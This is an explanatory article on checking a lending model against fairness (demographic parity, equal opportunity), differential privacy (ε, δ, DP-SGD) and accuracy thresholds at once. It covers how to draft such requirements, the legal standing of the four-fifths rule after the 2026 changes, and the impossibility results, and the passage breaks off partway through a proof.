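# Checking whether a trained model meets fairness, privacy and accuracy thresholds at once

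## What the three requirements say and what kind of claim each is

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories. Banks use classifiers to approve or refuse loans, employers use them to screen applications, and hospitals use them to identify patients who need treatment. To build a machine-learning classifier, a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit past cases whose outcomes the developer already knows.

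An organisation that uses such a model to make decisions about people may have to answer for how it treats different groups of applicants, what the model reveals about the people in the training records, and how often the decisions are right. A joint requirement turns these obligations into numerical limits that a single model must meet at once: a maximum disparity between groups, a maximum privacy budget and a minimum accuracy.

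Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025) call the combination of fairness, privacy and accuracy a paradox in *FAIRPLAI*, a framework for choosing among such models. The random noise that protects individuals can harm small groups the most, and correcting a disparity often requires group data that privacy rules restrict. Some of that conflict is mathematical and some is an engineering problem. Either way, whoever checks a model has to assess different kinds of claim, and good evidence for one can be worthless for another.

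### Accuracy and disparity

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Developers measure it on held-out data, which are labelled records that they use neither to train the model nor to choose it. The training records are a poor test because the algorithm has already fitted the model to them. Other scores are sometimes more useful than accuracy. A hospital may care more about recall, the share of sick patients that the model identifies, and a fraud team may care more about precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud. A required minimum works the same way for any of these scores.

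To measure disparity, the checker divides people by a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age. The checker needs this attribute even when the model never receives it, because other features can stand in for the attribute and disparity can remain. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) discusses this problem as "redundant encodings".

Write Ŷ = 1 when the model approves an applicant, Y = 1 when the applicant would in fact repay, and G for the applicant's group, A or B. The common criteria are then:

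- Demographic parity, equal approval rates: Pr[Ŷ = 1 | G = A] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | G = B].
- Equal opportunity, equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups: Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B].
- Equalized odds, which adds equal false positive rates, the same equation with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1.

Real models almost never reach exact equality, so a check measures the difference between the two sides, called the disparity. The model passes if the disparity is no larger than the disparity threshold, Δ. Equalized odds produces two differences, and a cautious checker requires the larger one to meet the threshold.

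A confusion matrix, a table of predictions against outcomes, is enough to compute all of these. Here are two invented matrices, one for each group of 100 applicants.

| | A: approved | A: refused | B: approved | B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 54 | 6 | 40 | 10 |
| Would default | 4 | 36 | 15 | 35 |

The model approves 58 of 100 applicants in group A and 55 of 100 in group B, so the demographic parity disparity is 0.03. Among those who would repay, it approves 54 of 60 in A (0.90) and 40 of 50 in B (0.80), so the equal opportunity disparity is 0.10. Among those who would default, it approves 4 of 40 in A (0.10) and 15 of 50 in B (0.30), a gap of 0.20. The equalized odds disparity is the larger of these last two gaps, 0.20. With Δ = 0.05, the model passes on demographic parity but fails on equal opportunity and equalized odds. Its overall accuracy is 82.5%.

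The approval rates are close only because the model offsets its rejections of good borrowers in group B by lending to bad ones. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, and also because it can rule out a perfect model. In the table, 60 people in A and 50 in B would repay, so a classifier that made no mistakes would have a disparity of 0.10 in approval rates and fail, though both of its other gaps would be zero. Demographic parity has the practical advantage that it can be computed without knowing who would have repaid. The other two criteria assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Hardt and colleagues also prove that situations which people might judge quite differently can produce identical statistics, so no criterion built from predictions, groups and outcomes alone can settle every question of fairness.

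The result also depends on how the formula compares approval rates. Some checkers use the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference, and the "80% rule" requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher. Approval rates of 6% and 2% meet a difference threshold of Δ = 0.05 but fail the 80% rule, because 2% is only a third of 6%. For more than two groups, *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares each group's rate with the rate for everybody else and takes the largest difference. For three equally large groups with approval rates of 40%, 45% and 50%, this method gives a disparity of 0.075, while comparing the highest rate with the lowest gives 0.10.

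### Differential privacy

A trained model can leak. Attackers have shown that they can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or reconstruct sensitive details from the model's outputs. Differential privacy limits how much any such attack can gain. A randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

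Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the procedure's own random choices. For training, the outcome is the finished model. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure".

At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. Suppose that training without Maria's record would have a 10% chance of producing a model that refuses her neighbour. Under pure differential privacy, adding her record can raise that chance to at most 27% or lower it to no less than 3.7%, and the same factor limits the change in the chance of any other outcome. The doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* states the bound in terms of betting odds, which cannot move by more than that factor. An attacker who starts at even odds that Maria's record was in the data can end up at most 73% sure, and one who starts at 10% can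 reach 23%. Sanchez and colleagues translate ε = 1 for lay readers as a promise that an observer cannot "confidently tell" whether someone's data was included, which is a little generous given that an attacker can go from 50% to 73% sure.

The δ term allows for rare failures, which can expose a person's entire record. For example, a procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ and otherwise reveals nothing satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With n records and δ = 1/n, it would expose one person on average. For this reason, *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends keeping δ below 1/n.

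The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what "differ in one record" means. For Abadi and colleagues, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) keeps the dataset size fixed and changes one record. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a pure guarantee of ε = 1 under the first definition may be only ε = 2 under the second. A record also need not be a person. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes a Facebook data release that protected single actions rather than whole users. If a borrower has three past loans in the training data, a pure guarantee of ε = 1 per record is only ε = 3 for the borrower, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of up to e^3,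 or about 20.

Differential privacy does not stop anyone from learning general facts. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a smoker whose insurer reads a study linking smoking to cancer. The smoker's premium may rise, but it would have risen anyway if the smoker had stayed out of the study, so under this definition the study leaked nothing. A lender's model may likewise rate people with irregular incomes as bad risks. The disparity threshold or the law, not the privacy budget, determines whether that is acceptable.

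### How DP-SGD works

Dwork and Roth call differential privacy "a definition, not an algorithm", and many procedures can satisfy it. For neural networks and similar models the standard one is DP-SGD, differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly computes, for a batch of training records, the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that the error shrinks. That direction is the gradient. Abadi and colleagues alter the loop as follows:

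1. Draw a random batch, with each record entering independently with a small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient for each record separately.
3. Clip: if a record's gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Move the parameters a small step against the result, and go back to step 1.

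Clipping ensures that one person's record can shift the sum of the gradients by at most C. Without it, a single unusual record could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. For σ = 4, the noise in each coordinate is typically four times C. The random batches also help, because most steps don't use any given person's record.

Each step adds to the privacy loss, and privacy accounting uses the known settings (q, σ and the number of steps) to calculate an upper bound on the total. Abadi and colleagues work through a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. The best general theorem then available gives ε ≈ 9.34. Their own method, the moments accountant, follows the distribution of the privacy loss more closely and gives ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run. The difference between the two figures comes entirely from the proof. A reported ε is an upper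 bound, so the true loss may be smaller.

The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists drawbacks of this protection: a marked loss of performance from the added noise, high sensitivity to settings such as the clipping limit, and a tendency to amplify existing biases. A developer who raises the noise level σ to meet the privacy threshold may therefore make the model more likely to miss the accuracy and fairness thresholds.

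### Composition and post-processing

Any check that involves a privacy budget relies on two rules. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) derives both from the definition of differential privacy, so they hold for every differentially private procedure.

Composition means that privacy budgets add up. If one analysis of a dataset satisfies ε₁ and another analysis of it satisfies ε₂, the two together satisfy ε₁ + ε₂. If a lender trains five candidate models on the same records, each at ε = 1, and releases all five, the combined ε is up to 5. Finer accounting can often give a lower total, as the moments accountant does for the steps of DP-SGD, but the total still grows as the data is reused.

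Under the post-processing property, anything computed from a differentially private output without going back to the private data causes no further privacy loss. After training, the lender can therefore score a million new applicants, compress the model or publish its parameters without using any more of the privacy budget for the training records.

The condition about not going back to the data is easy to break, partly because "post-processing" has another meaning in the fairness literature. Yaghini and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper that it means any correction applied after training there, such as giving each group its own cut-off score. Hardt and colleagues choose such cut-offs using the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes. If the lender estimates that distribution from the training records, the correction uses private data again and needs its own privacy budget. If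 the lender estimates it from held-out records, the correction exposes the people in those records instead. Corrections made before training can weaken the privacy guarantee even more. Yaghini and colleagues analyse a filter that drops training records until the groups' rates match to within a tolerance. One person's record can change which other records get through the filter, and for two groups and a tolerance of 0.05 their theorem multiplies the provable ε by three.

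### Two estimates and a proof

Accuracy and disparity are properties of one model on one population, and they can be measured without knowing how the developer built the model. Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome, which can be estimated from a sample of labelled cases. They ignore sampling error because, they argue, a few well-balanced quantities are easy to estimate. A checker whose sample includes a small group cannot assume this, and every accuracy or disparity figure needs a margin of error.

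The privacy budget ε is a property of the training procedure, so inspecting the finished model cannot reveal it. Two programs can output exactly the same parameters and have different privacy budgets. One ignores its training data and always outputs those numbers, so it has ε = 0. The other calculates them from people's records without adding noise. It has no finite ε, because changing a single record can turn a certain outcome into an impossible one. The two resulting models have the same accuracy and the same disparity on any population.

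Running the procedure repeatedly would not help much either. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, consider a tester who can run a procedure on any database as often as they like and observe the results. With no other information, no number of runs can verify pure differential privacy. Even for a weakened (ε, δ) version, which may fail on a few unlucky databases, the tester needs about 1/δ² runs per database. At δ = 10⁻⁸, a value they treat as typical, that is 10¹⁶ training runs. They also prove that verifying a guarantee is at least as hard as breaking it, so a privacy budget that is easy to confirm from outside cannot have been a strong one. An attack on the procedure can still expose a false claim, but withstanding the attack does not establish that the claim is true. That requires a proof from the steps of the training procedure, together with evidence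 that the code followed those steps.

A joint check therefore combines estimates of accuracy and disparity with a proof of the privacy budget ε. If the lender starts doing business in another region, accuracy and disparity may change, while ε stays the same. More held-out data makes only the two estimates more precise. If the developer loses the code and the logs, anyone can still measure the disparity, but there is no longer any evidence for the privacy claim.

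### The lender's model

In this example, a lender is about to put a model into use. Its approval rates for two groups may differ by no more than 0.05, its privacy budget is ε = 1, and its accuracy must be at least 0.80. These thresholds are examples from Sanchez and colleagues, and the rest of the case is invented. The lender has 2,000 held-out applicants, 1,600 from group A and 400 from group B. The model approves 736 applicants in A (46%) and 172 in B (43%). Its predictions are correct for 1,640 of the 2,000. The developer states that training satisfied ε = 1.

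| Requirement | Threshold | Figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity (demographic parity) | at most 0.05 | 0.03 | counts on 2,000 held-out applicants |
| Privacy budget | ε at most 1 | ε = 1 | the developer's claim about the training |
| Accuracy | at least 0.80 | 0.82 | counts on the same 2,000 applicants |

The model's reported figures meet all three thresholds, but whether it really meets the joint requirement is still open. The measured disparity depends on a small group, and nine fewer approvals among the 400 applicants in B would have raised it to 0.0525, over the threshold. The privacy figure is exactly at its limit, and the lender has no evidence for it beyond the developer's claim. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that vendors of differential privacy software may promise that nobody could ever be re-identified. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential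 Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) explains how to judge such promises.

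## Writing the thresholds down so that they can be checked

The lender's three thresholds are 0.05, 1 and 0.80. Two honest checkers given only these numbers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, because the numbers don't specify which rates to compare, whose data the privacy budget protects or how much sampling error to accept. Whoever drafts the requirement has to settle these points before anyone measures the model.

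### The disparity limit

The drafter first has to name the fairness measure. With a limit of 0.05, the earlier table of 200 applicants passes demographic parity but fails equal opportunity. Everyday wording does not distinguish the measures well. When Sanchez and colleagues tested a method for turning plain-language goals into thresholds, equal opportunity and equalized odds were among the goals most often confused.

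The drafter then has to choose between a difference and a ratio, and a model can pass either test while failing the other. Approval rates of 10% and 7% meet Δ = 0.05 but fail the four-fifths (or 80%) rule, because their ratio is 0.70. Rates of 90% and 80% fail Δ = 0.05 but pass the four-fifths rule. If the higher rate is p, the four-fifths rule allows a gap of 0.2p, so it is stricter than Δ = 0.05 when p is below 25% and looser when p is above it. A ratio also depends on which outcome the checker counts. Approval rates of 10% and 7% correspond to refusal rates of 90% and 93%. The difference is 0.03 for both outcomes, but the ratio is 0.70 for approvals and 0.97 for refusals.

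A limit of "five percent" is also ambiguous, because it can mean percentage points or a relative difference. Approval rates of 50% and 46% are four percentage points apart, which passes, but the lower rate is 8% below the higher, which fails. Rounding can also decide a close case, since 0.054 meets a limit of 0.05 only if the checker rounds to two decimals first.

When there are several groups, the result depends on how the gaps between them are combined. Suppose a model approves 50% of the majority group and 50%, 49% and 38% of three smaller groups. Sanchez and colleagues average the gaps between each smaller group and the majority, which gives 0.043, and the model passes. But the largest gap is 0.12. In an average, small gaps for two groups can offset a large gap for the third, so a limit meant to protect every group should apply to the largest gap.

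Checking each attribute separately can miss a disparity between combinations of attributes. Suppose a model approves 50% of the men and 40% of the women in one ethnic group, and 40% of the men and 50% of the women in another, and all four groups are the same size. Men and women then both have an approval rate of 45%, as do both ethnic groups, so checking sex and ethnicity separately finds no disparity. Comparing the four combinations finds a gap of 10 percentage points.

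The choice of population can also change whether a model passes. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants in the north and 30% in the south, regardless of group. If 80% of group A but only 40% of group B live in the north, the overall approval rates are 54% and 42%. The model passes within each region, where the groups have equal approval rates, but fails nationally because of the 12-point gap. The drafter should also state whether the limit applies to the model's output or to the final decision, because a loan officer who reviews refusals can remove a gap or create one.

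### The privacy budget

A privacy requirement of ε = 1 is incomplete without a value for δ. Suppose a procedure adds Gaussian noise to one sum before publishing it, and the noise has a standard deviation four times the most that any one record can change the sum. At ε = 1, the smallest δ for which the guarantee holds is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The procedure therefore meets a requirement of ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵ but not one with δ = 10⁻⁶.

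The choice of protected unit can matter more. For the borrower with three loans, ε = 1 per record became ε = 3 per person. The drafter therefore has to state whether the requirement protects a record or a person, and whether neighbouring datasets differ by an added or removed record or by a changed one. The drafter also has to state which computations the privacy budget covers, because the final training run may stay within the budget when the whole search for a model, including the rejected candidates, does not.

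### Accuracy, error and priorities

Accuracy can be a poor measure when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 85% of applicants would repay, a program that approves everybody has an accuracy of 0.85. Its disparity is zero on every measure used here, and ε = 0 because it ignores the training data. It therefore meets all three of the lender's thresholds, even though it is useless for choosing between applicants. To exclude it, the drafter can set the accuracy floor above this program's accuracy or add a second floor, for example on the share of defaulters the model refuses.

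The allowed probability of a wrong pass determines how much evidence the checker needs. With the lender's samples of 1,600 and 400 applicants, a model whose true disparity was just over 0.05 would produce the lender's figure of 0.03 or lower nearly a quarter of the time. So the lender's model passes if the requirement concerns only the measured figure, but fails if the checker may wrongly pass a bad model at most 5% of the time.

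Finally, the drafter has to say which thresholds, if any, can be relaxed if no model meets them all. One candidate might have a disparity of 0.06 and an accuracy of 0.82, and another a disparity of 0.04 and an accuracy of 0.79. The lender would choose the first if accuracy had priority and the second if fairness did, and would release neither if all the limits were firm.

With invented choices for the missing items, the lender's full requirement is:

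| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Fairness measure | demographic parity, as an unrounded difference in approval rates |
| Groups | A and B |
| Disparity threshold | Δ = 0.05 |
| Privacy budget | ε at most 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶, for the whole procedure, including the choice among candidates |
| Protected unit | one borrower with all of that person's loans, added or removed |
| Performance | accuracy of at least 0.80 |
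| Population | everyone who applies in the lender's present regions, judged by the model's own output |
| Probability of a wrong pass | at most 5% |
| If no model meets every threshold | no release |

### The policy tuple and its verbal bands

Sanchez and colleagues propose a standard form for such requirements, the policy tuple (F, Δ, ε, A, M, π). F is the fairness measure, A the sensitive attributes, M the performance measure and π the priority rule, such as putting constraints before accuracy. Stakeholders state their goals in a controlled vocabulary, and a fixed procedure converts the words to numbers. A "selection contract" then records those numbers, the chosen model and the reasons for choosing it. This makes it harder for a developer to change the goal later without anyone noticing.

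The tuple has no field for δ, the protected unit, the population or the probability of a wrong pass. Sanchez and colleagues also use M for both the measure and its minimum. When they describe how to build the tuple, they shorten it to (F, Δ, ε, M), which leaves out the groups and the priority rule, either of which can change a verdict.

Stakeholders use words to choose how strict the limits are. The last column of this table, which is not part of the proposal, gives an example of what the loosest value in each band permits. The privacy figures assume pure differential privacy and an attacker who initially believes there is a 50% chance that a person's record was in the data.

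| Limit | Word | Range | What the loosest value permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | strict | Δ up to 0.03 | approval rates of 3% and 0% |
| Disparity | moderate | Δ up to 0.05 | approval rates of 5% and 0% |
| Disparity | lenient | Δ up to 0.1 | approval rates of 10% and 0% |
| Privacy | very strong | ε from 0.1 to 0.5 | attacker becomes 62% sure |
| Privacy | strong | ε between 0.5 and 1 | attacker becomes 73% sure |
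| Privacy | moderate | ε between 1 and 3 | attacker becomes 95% sure |

Sanchez and colleagues give no source or derivation for these ranges, which are hard to justify except by convention. The attacker's certainty rises smoothly with ε, including at the cutoffs of 0.5, 1 and 3, and "moderate" is an odd word for a limit that allows an attacker to go from 50% to 95% certainty. The value ε = 1, which they use in their own example and as the hard limit in their experiments, falls into no band because both neighbouring ranges exclude it. The disparity bands ignore the approval rate. A gap of 0.05 is minor when a lender approves 60% of applicants, but when it approves 5% of one group, the same gap allows it to reject everyone in the other.

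A convention is still useful if everybody applies it in the same way. In their tests of this consistency, the procedure produced exactly the intended tuple for 86% of plain-language requests on average, so about one request in seven had at least one error. Participants picked the right explanation of a given tuple 91% of the time. The tests did not address whether 0.05 is a suitable limit for loans.

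### The four-fifths rule and its legal standing

The best-known official fairness threshold comes from US employment law. The EEOC (1978), which enforces the ban on job discrimination, issued it with three other federal agencies in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The employer must then show that the procedure is a valid way to select people for the job.

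Under the same paragraph, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants atypical. The agencies usually examine the parts of a selection process only if the whole process has an adverse impact, so a screening model could fail the ratio without drawing their attention.

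*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, a law review article by Raghavan and Kim that predates the changes of 2026, shows that US courts treat the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb. It was never a legal pass mark, because a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact (a practice that disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it). *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that the rule can often produce large statistical errors, both flagging employers who treat groups equally and clearing employers who do not.

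Raghavan and Kim illustrate the problem with two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The first has 100 applicants of each sex and the second has ten. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for disadvantaging men instead. Courts therefore often ask whether a gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. That test suits a lawsuit, in which the plaintiff has to show that a disparity exists. But a developer who wants to certify a model has to show that the disparity is small, and "no significant difference" is poor evidence of that because it is easiest to obtain with very little data. Even the firm with 200 applicants would pass at the usual 5% level, despite a gap of ten percentage points.

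The rule's official standing weakened sharply in 2026. On June 9 the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion on the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that covers employment. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to likely intent and push employers towards decisions based on race. Other agencies followed:

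- OPM, the federal government's personnel office, issued an interim rule that removes references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.
- The Labor Department rescinded the rules for federal contractors that contained the guidelines, with effect from October 26, as HR Daily Advisor reported.
- The Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

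The EEOC's own rescission was the last major step. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. A company that wants to use the ratio should therefore write the formula into its requirement instead of citing the regulation.

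The statute has not changed, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves private claims and state-law claims in place. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. She argues that the central question is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires, but choosing a value of Δ does not answer that question.

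US employers now face legal risk whether they ignore a disparity or try to reduce it. They may still lose a private lawsuit if they ignore it, but adjusting a model to reduce a racial disparity may conflict with the Office of Legal Counsel's view that even neutral measures are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. These particular rules concern jobs, not loans, so they don't apply to the lender in the example.

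### Official guidance on privacy and accuracy

Official sources are even less specific about ε. NIST's guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees set no maximum, and they treat ε and the protected unit as a pair because neither means much without the other.

The published privacy values used in real deployments are far above the lender's. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the 2020 redistricting data. Google announced in 2022 that it had trained a language model for its phone keyboard with ε = 8.9 and the same δ. At ε = 19.61, the factor e^ε is over 300 million, so the formal bound by itself guarantees very little privacy, although the true privacy loss may be much smaller. These figures are evidence of what organisations found workable, but a lender cannot cite them as proof that a value is safe.

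The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and their providers to declare that level in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum. It also allows providers to process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions include that other data would not be good enough for the purpose and that the provider deletes the sensitive data afterwards. The Act can therefore give a lender a legal basis for measuring a disparity between ethnic groups, but it does not set a value for Δ.

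### Who should choose the numbers

Yaghini and colleagues compare model makers to polluting industries. They argue that companies will pursue accuracy without being told to, so a regulator should limit disparity and ε the way environmental agencies limit emissions. The regulator would first study the frontier, the set of models that cannot be improved on one requirement without getting worse on another. In their example, a face image classifier may decline to answer some queries. At ε = 3, it answered 84% of queries under a disparity limit of 0.05. With a limit of 0.10, it could answer up to 89%, and its accuracy rose by 1.5%. Yaghini and colleagues consider the choice between these two settings a social one that engineers should not make.

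Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, object to setting the same disparity limit for every dataset. They imagine one community where crime rates are the same for all racial groups and another where historical factors have made them unequal. The same limit would reduce accuracy much more in the second community, so they propose estimating which disparities are achievable at a given accuracy for each dataset. Sanchez and colleagues also start with what is achievable and let stakeholders choose from it.

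This approach may accommodate the historical factors that the limit was meant to counteract. If the limit is based on the data, the groups with the worst history get the weakest protection. A developer who searches badly will also find a worse frontier and may get a looser limit. Fixed limits also have problems. A regulator who has not seen the data may choose a Δ that no useful model can meet. Raghavan and Kim also warn that developers can game a parity test once it becomes a target for training.

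There is a stronger case for fixing a number in advance for privacy than for disparity. At a given ε and δ, the bound on what an attacker can gain is the same for every dataset, so a regulator can judge it without seeing the data. The meaning of a disparity of 0.05 depends on the approval rate, and the accuracy lost in reaching it depends on the population. A regulator could therefore cap ε and set an outer limit on disparity, and let the lender and its applicants' representatives agree on a stricter Δ after seeing the frontier. They would have to agree before anyone ran the final check on the held-out data, because a lender that has already measured a disparity of 0.03 can propose a threshold that its model will pass.

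## What has been proved about meeting all three at once

A lender's thresholds may be impossible to meet even if they are precise. Some combinations of disparity and accuracy are arithmetically impossible for any model, however much data the lender collects. The impossibility theorems that also involve privacy sound more general, but they rest on narrower assumptions.

### Demographic parity when repayment rates differ

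Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, and that 60% of A and 30% of B would repay. These shares are the groups' base rates. A perfect predictor approves exactly the people who would repay, so its approval rates are 60% and 30% and its disparity is 0.30. To bring the disparity down to 0.05, the lender has to move the approval rates towards each other by 25 percentage points in total. Each point costs at least one error per 100 people in the group. If the lender approves only 35 of every 100 people in A when 60 would repay, for example, it must refuse at least 25 good borrowers. The share of wrong decisions over both groups is therefore at least

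0.5 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.125.

No model can be more than 87.5% accurate under these conditions, which rules out an accuracy threshold of 90% but not one of 80%.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general version for exact demographic parity: the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Their proof follows the same route. A group's error rate is at least the distance between its approval rate and its base rate, and if both groups have the same approval rate, the two distances together must span the gap between the base rates. A permitted disparity of Δ reduces the required sum by Δ. For two groups of equal size, the highest possible accuracy is then:

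| Difference in base rates | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.05 | Δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 95% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 85% | 87.5% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |

When the groups differ in size, the solution with the lowest overall error puts all the errors in the smaller one. If B makes up 20% of applicants, the lender can leave A's approval rate at 60% and raise B's from 30% to 55%. The overall error is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, so even an accuracy floor of 0.95 can be met. But a quarter of the people in B now receive loans they will not repay. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall error can stay small while a minority group has a large error.

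These figures are ceilings for a predictor that knows every outcome in advance. A real model already makes mistakes, and the errors that parity causes in a perfect predictor can't just be added to them. If an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying, refusal is wrong 45% of the time and approval 55% of the time, so switching from refusal to approval adds 0.10 errors on average, whereas switching a perfect predictor's decision always adds one. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that the most accurate classifier within a demographic parity limit switches these borderline decisions first. That classifier starts from a cut-off of 50% in both groups, then raises one group's cut-off and lowers the other's until the disparity meets the limit. A lender can therefore use the base-rate calculation to reject an impossible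 requirement, but not to predict how much accuracy a real model will lose.

### Equal opportunity when outcomes are uncertain

The base-rate calculation does not apply to equal opportunity or equalized odds, because a perfect predictor satisfies both no matter how much the base rates differ.

A perfect predictor can exist only if the features determine the outcome. In lending, two people with identical files can behave differently, so even the best classifier makes mistakes, and those mistakes may fall mostly on one group. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) shows how severe this problem can be. The following table restates one of the paper's examples as 800 loan applicants, whom the lender can distinguish only by group and one feature.

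| Group | Feature | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| A | high | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| B | low | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| B | high | 100 | 75 (75%) |

Approving everybody is right for 520 of the 800 applicants, or 65%. The most accurate classifier refuses the 300 applicants in B with the low feature and is right for 550, or 68.75%. It approves all the good borrowers in A but only 75 of the 210 good borrowers in B, so the equal opportunity disparity is 0.64.

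Refusing only some of those 300 applicants doesn't help. If the lender refuses 20 of them, on average it avoids 11 bad loans and loses 9 good ones, a gain of two correct decisions. Those nine people are 4.3% of B's good borrowers, so equal opportunity requires the lender to refuse 4.3% of A's good borrowers too, about 13 people. Good borrowers in A outnumber bad ones by at least three to one, so those refusals avoid only about four bad loans, and the lender loses roughly nine correct decisions to gain two. Refusing more applicants gives the same ratio of losses to gains or a worse one. The most accurate classifier with exact equal opportunity therefore approves everybody.

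A constant classifier gives everyone the same answer, and trivial accuracy is the accuracy of the best constant classifier. Pinzón and colleagues prove, without assuming any privacy requirement, that whenever the features can take at least two values, there is a distribution on which no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity can exceed trivial accuracy.

A nonzero disparity threshold reduces the conflict only slightly in this example. With Δ = 0.05, the lender can refuse about 23 of the 300 applicants without changing its decisions for group A, which raises its accuracy from 65% to 65.3%. Better information would help more, such as a feature that distinguishes the 135 good borrowers among those 300 from the 165 bad ones.

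Pinzón and colleagues also show that a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity exactly and still beat every constant classifier if each group contains some people who are more likely than not to repay and some who are less likely than not. When approving everyone is the best constant choice, the lender can refuse a few unlikely payers in both groups, in proportions that keep the true positive rates equal, and each refusal lowers the expected error. The example doesn't meet this condition because group A has no unlikely payers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2024) also characterizes when the two requirements are compatible. The condition guarantees only some improvement over a constant classifier, which may be far less than an accuracy threshold requires.

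Equal error rates, a different criterion, conflict with accuracy whenever one group is harder to predict. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves that if the groups' error rates are equal, the overall error is at least the lowest error achievable on the harder group. If the best possible error rates are 5% in A and 20% in B, the lender can equalize them only by making worse decisions in A, and overall accuracy cannot exceed 80%. Than also concludes that learning from finite data causes disparity even when a perfect rule exists, but the theorem behind this is weak. It shows only that, in the worst case, the expected ratio between the groups' error rates is at least 1/4, and perfect equality, a ratio of 1, satisfies that bound.

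### The impossibility theorem for pure differential privacy

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) stated in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that pure differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates between groups, even for an algorithm that knows the whole distribution. Later authors cite the result as saying that no learning algorithm with both pure differential privacy and equal opportunity can be more accurate than a constant classifier. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found a gap in the 2019 proof and proved a stronger theorem that also covers approximate fairness and most of the common fairness measures.

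1. **Every possible classifier is possible on every dataset.** With δ = 0, the probability of an outcome on one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability on a neighbouring dataset. If the second probability is zero, the first must be zero too. So changing one record can never make a possible classifier impossible. Since changing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, a classifier that training can produce from one dataset has a positive probability on all of them.
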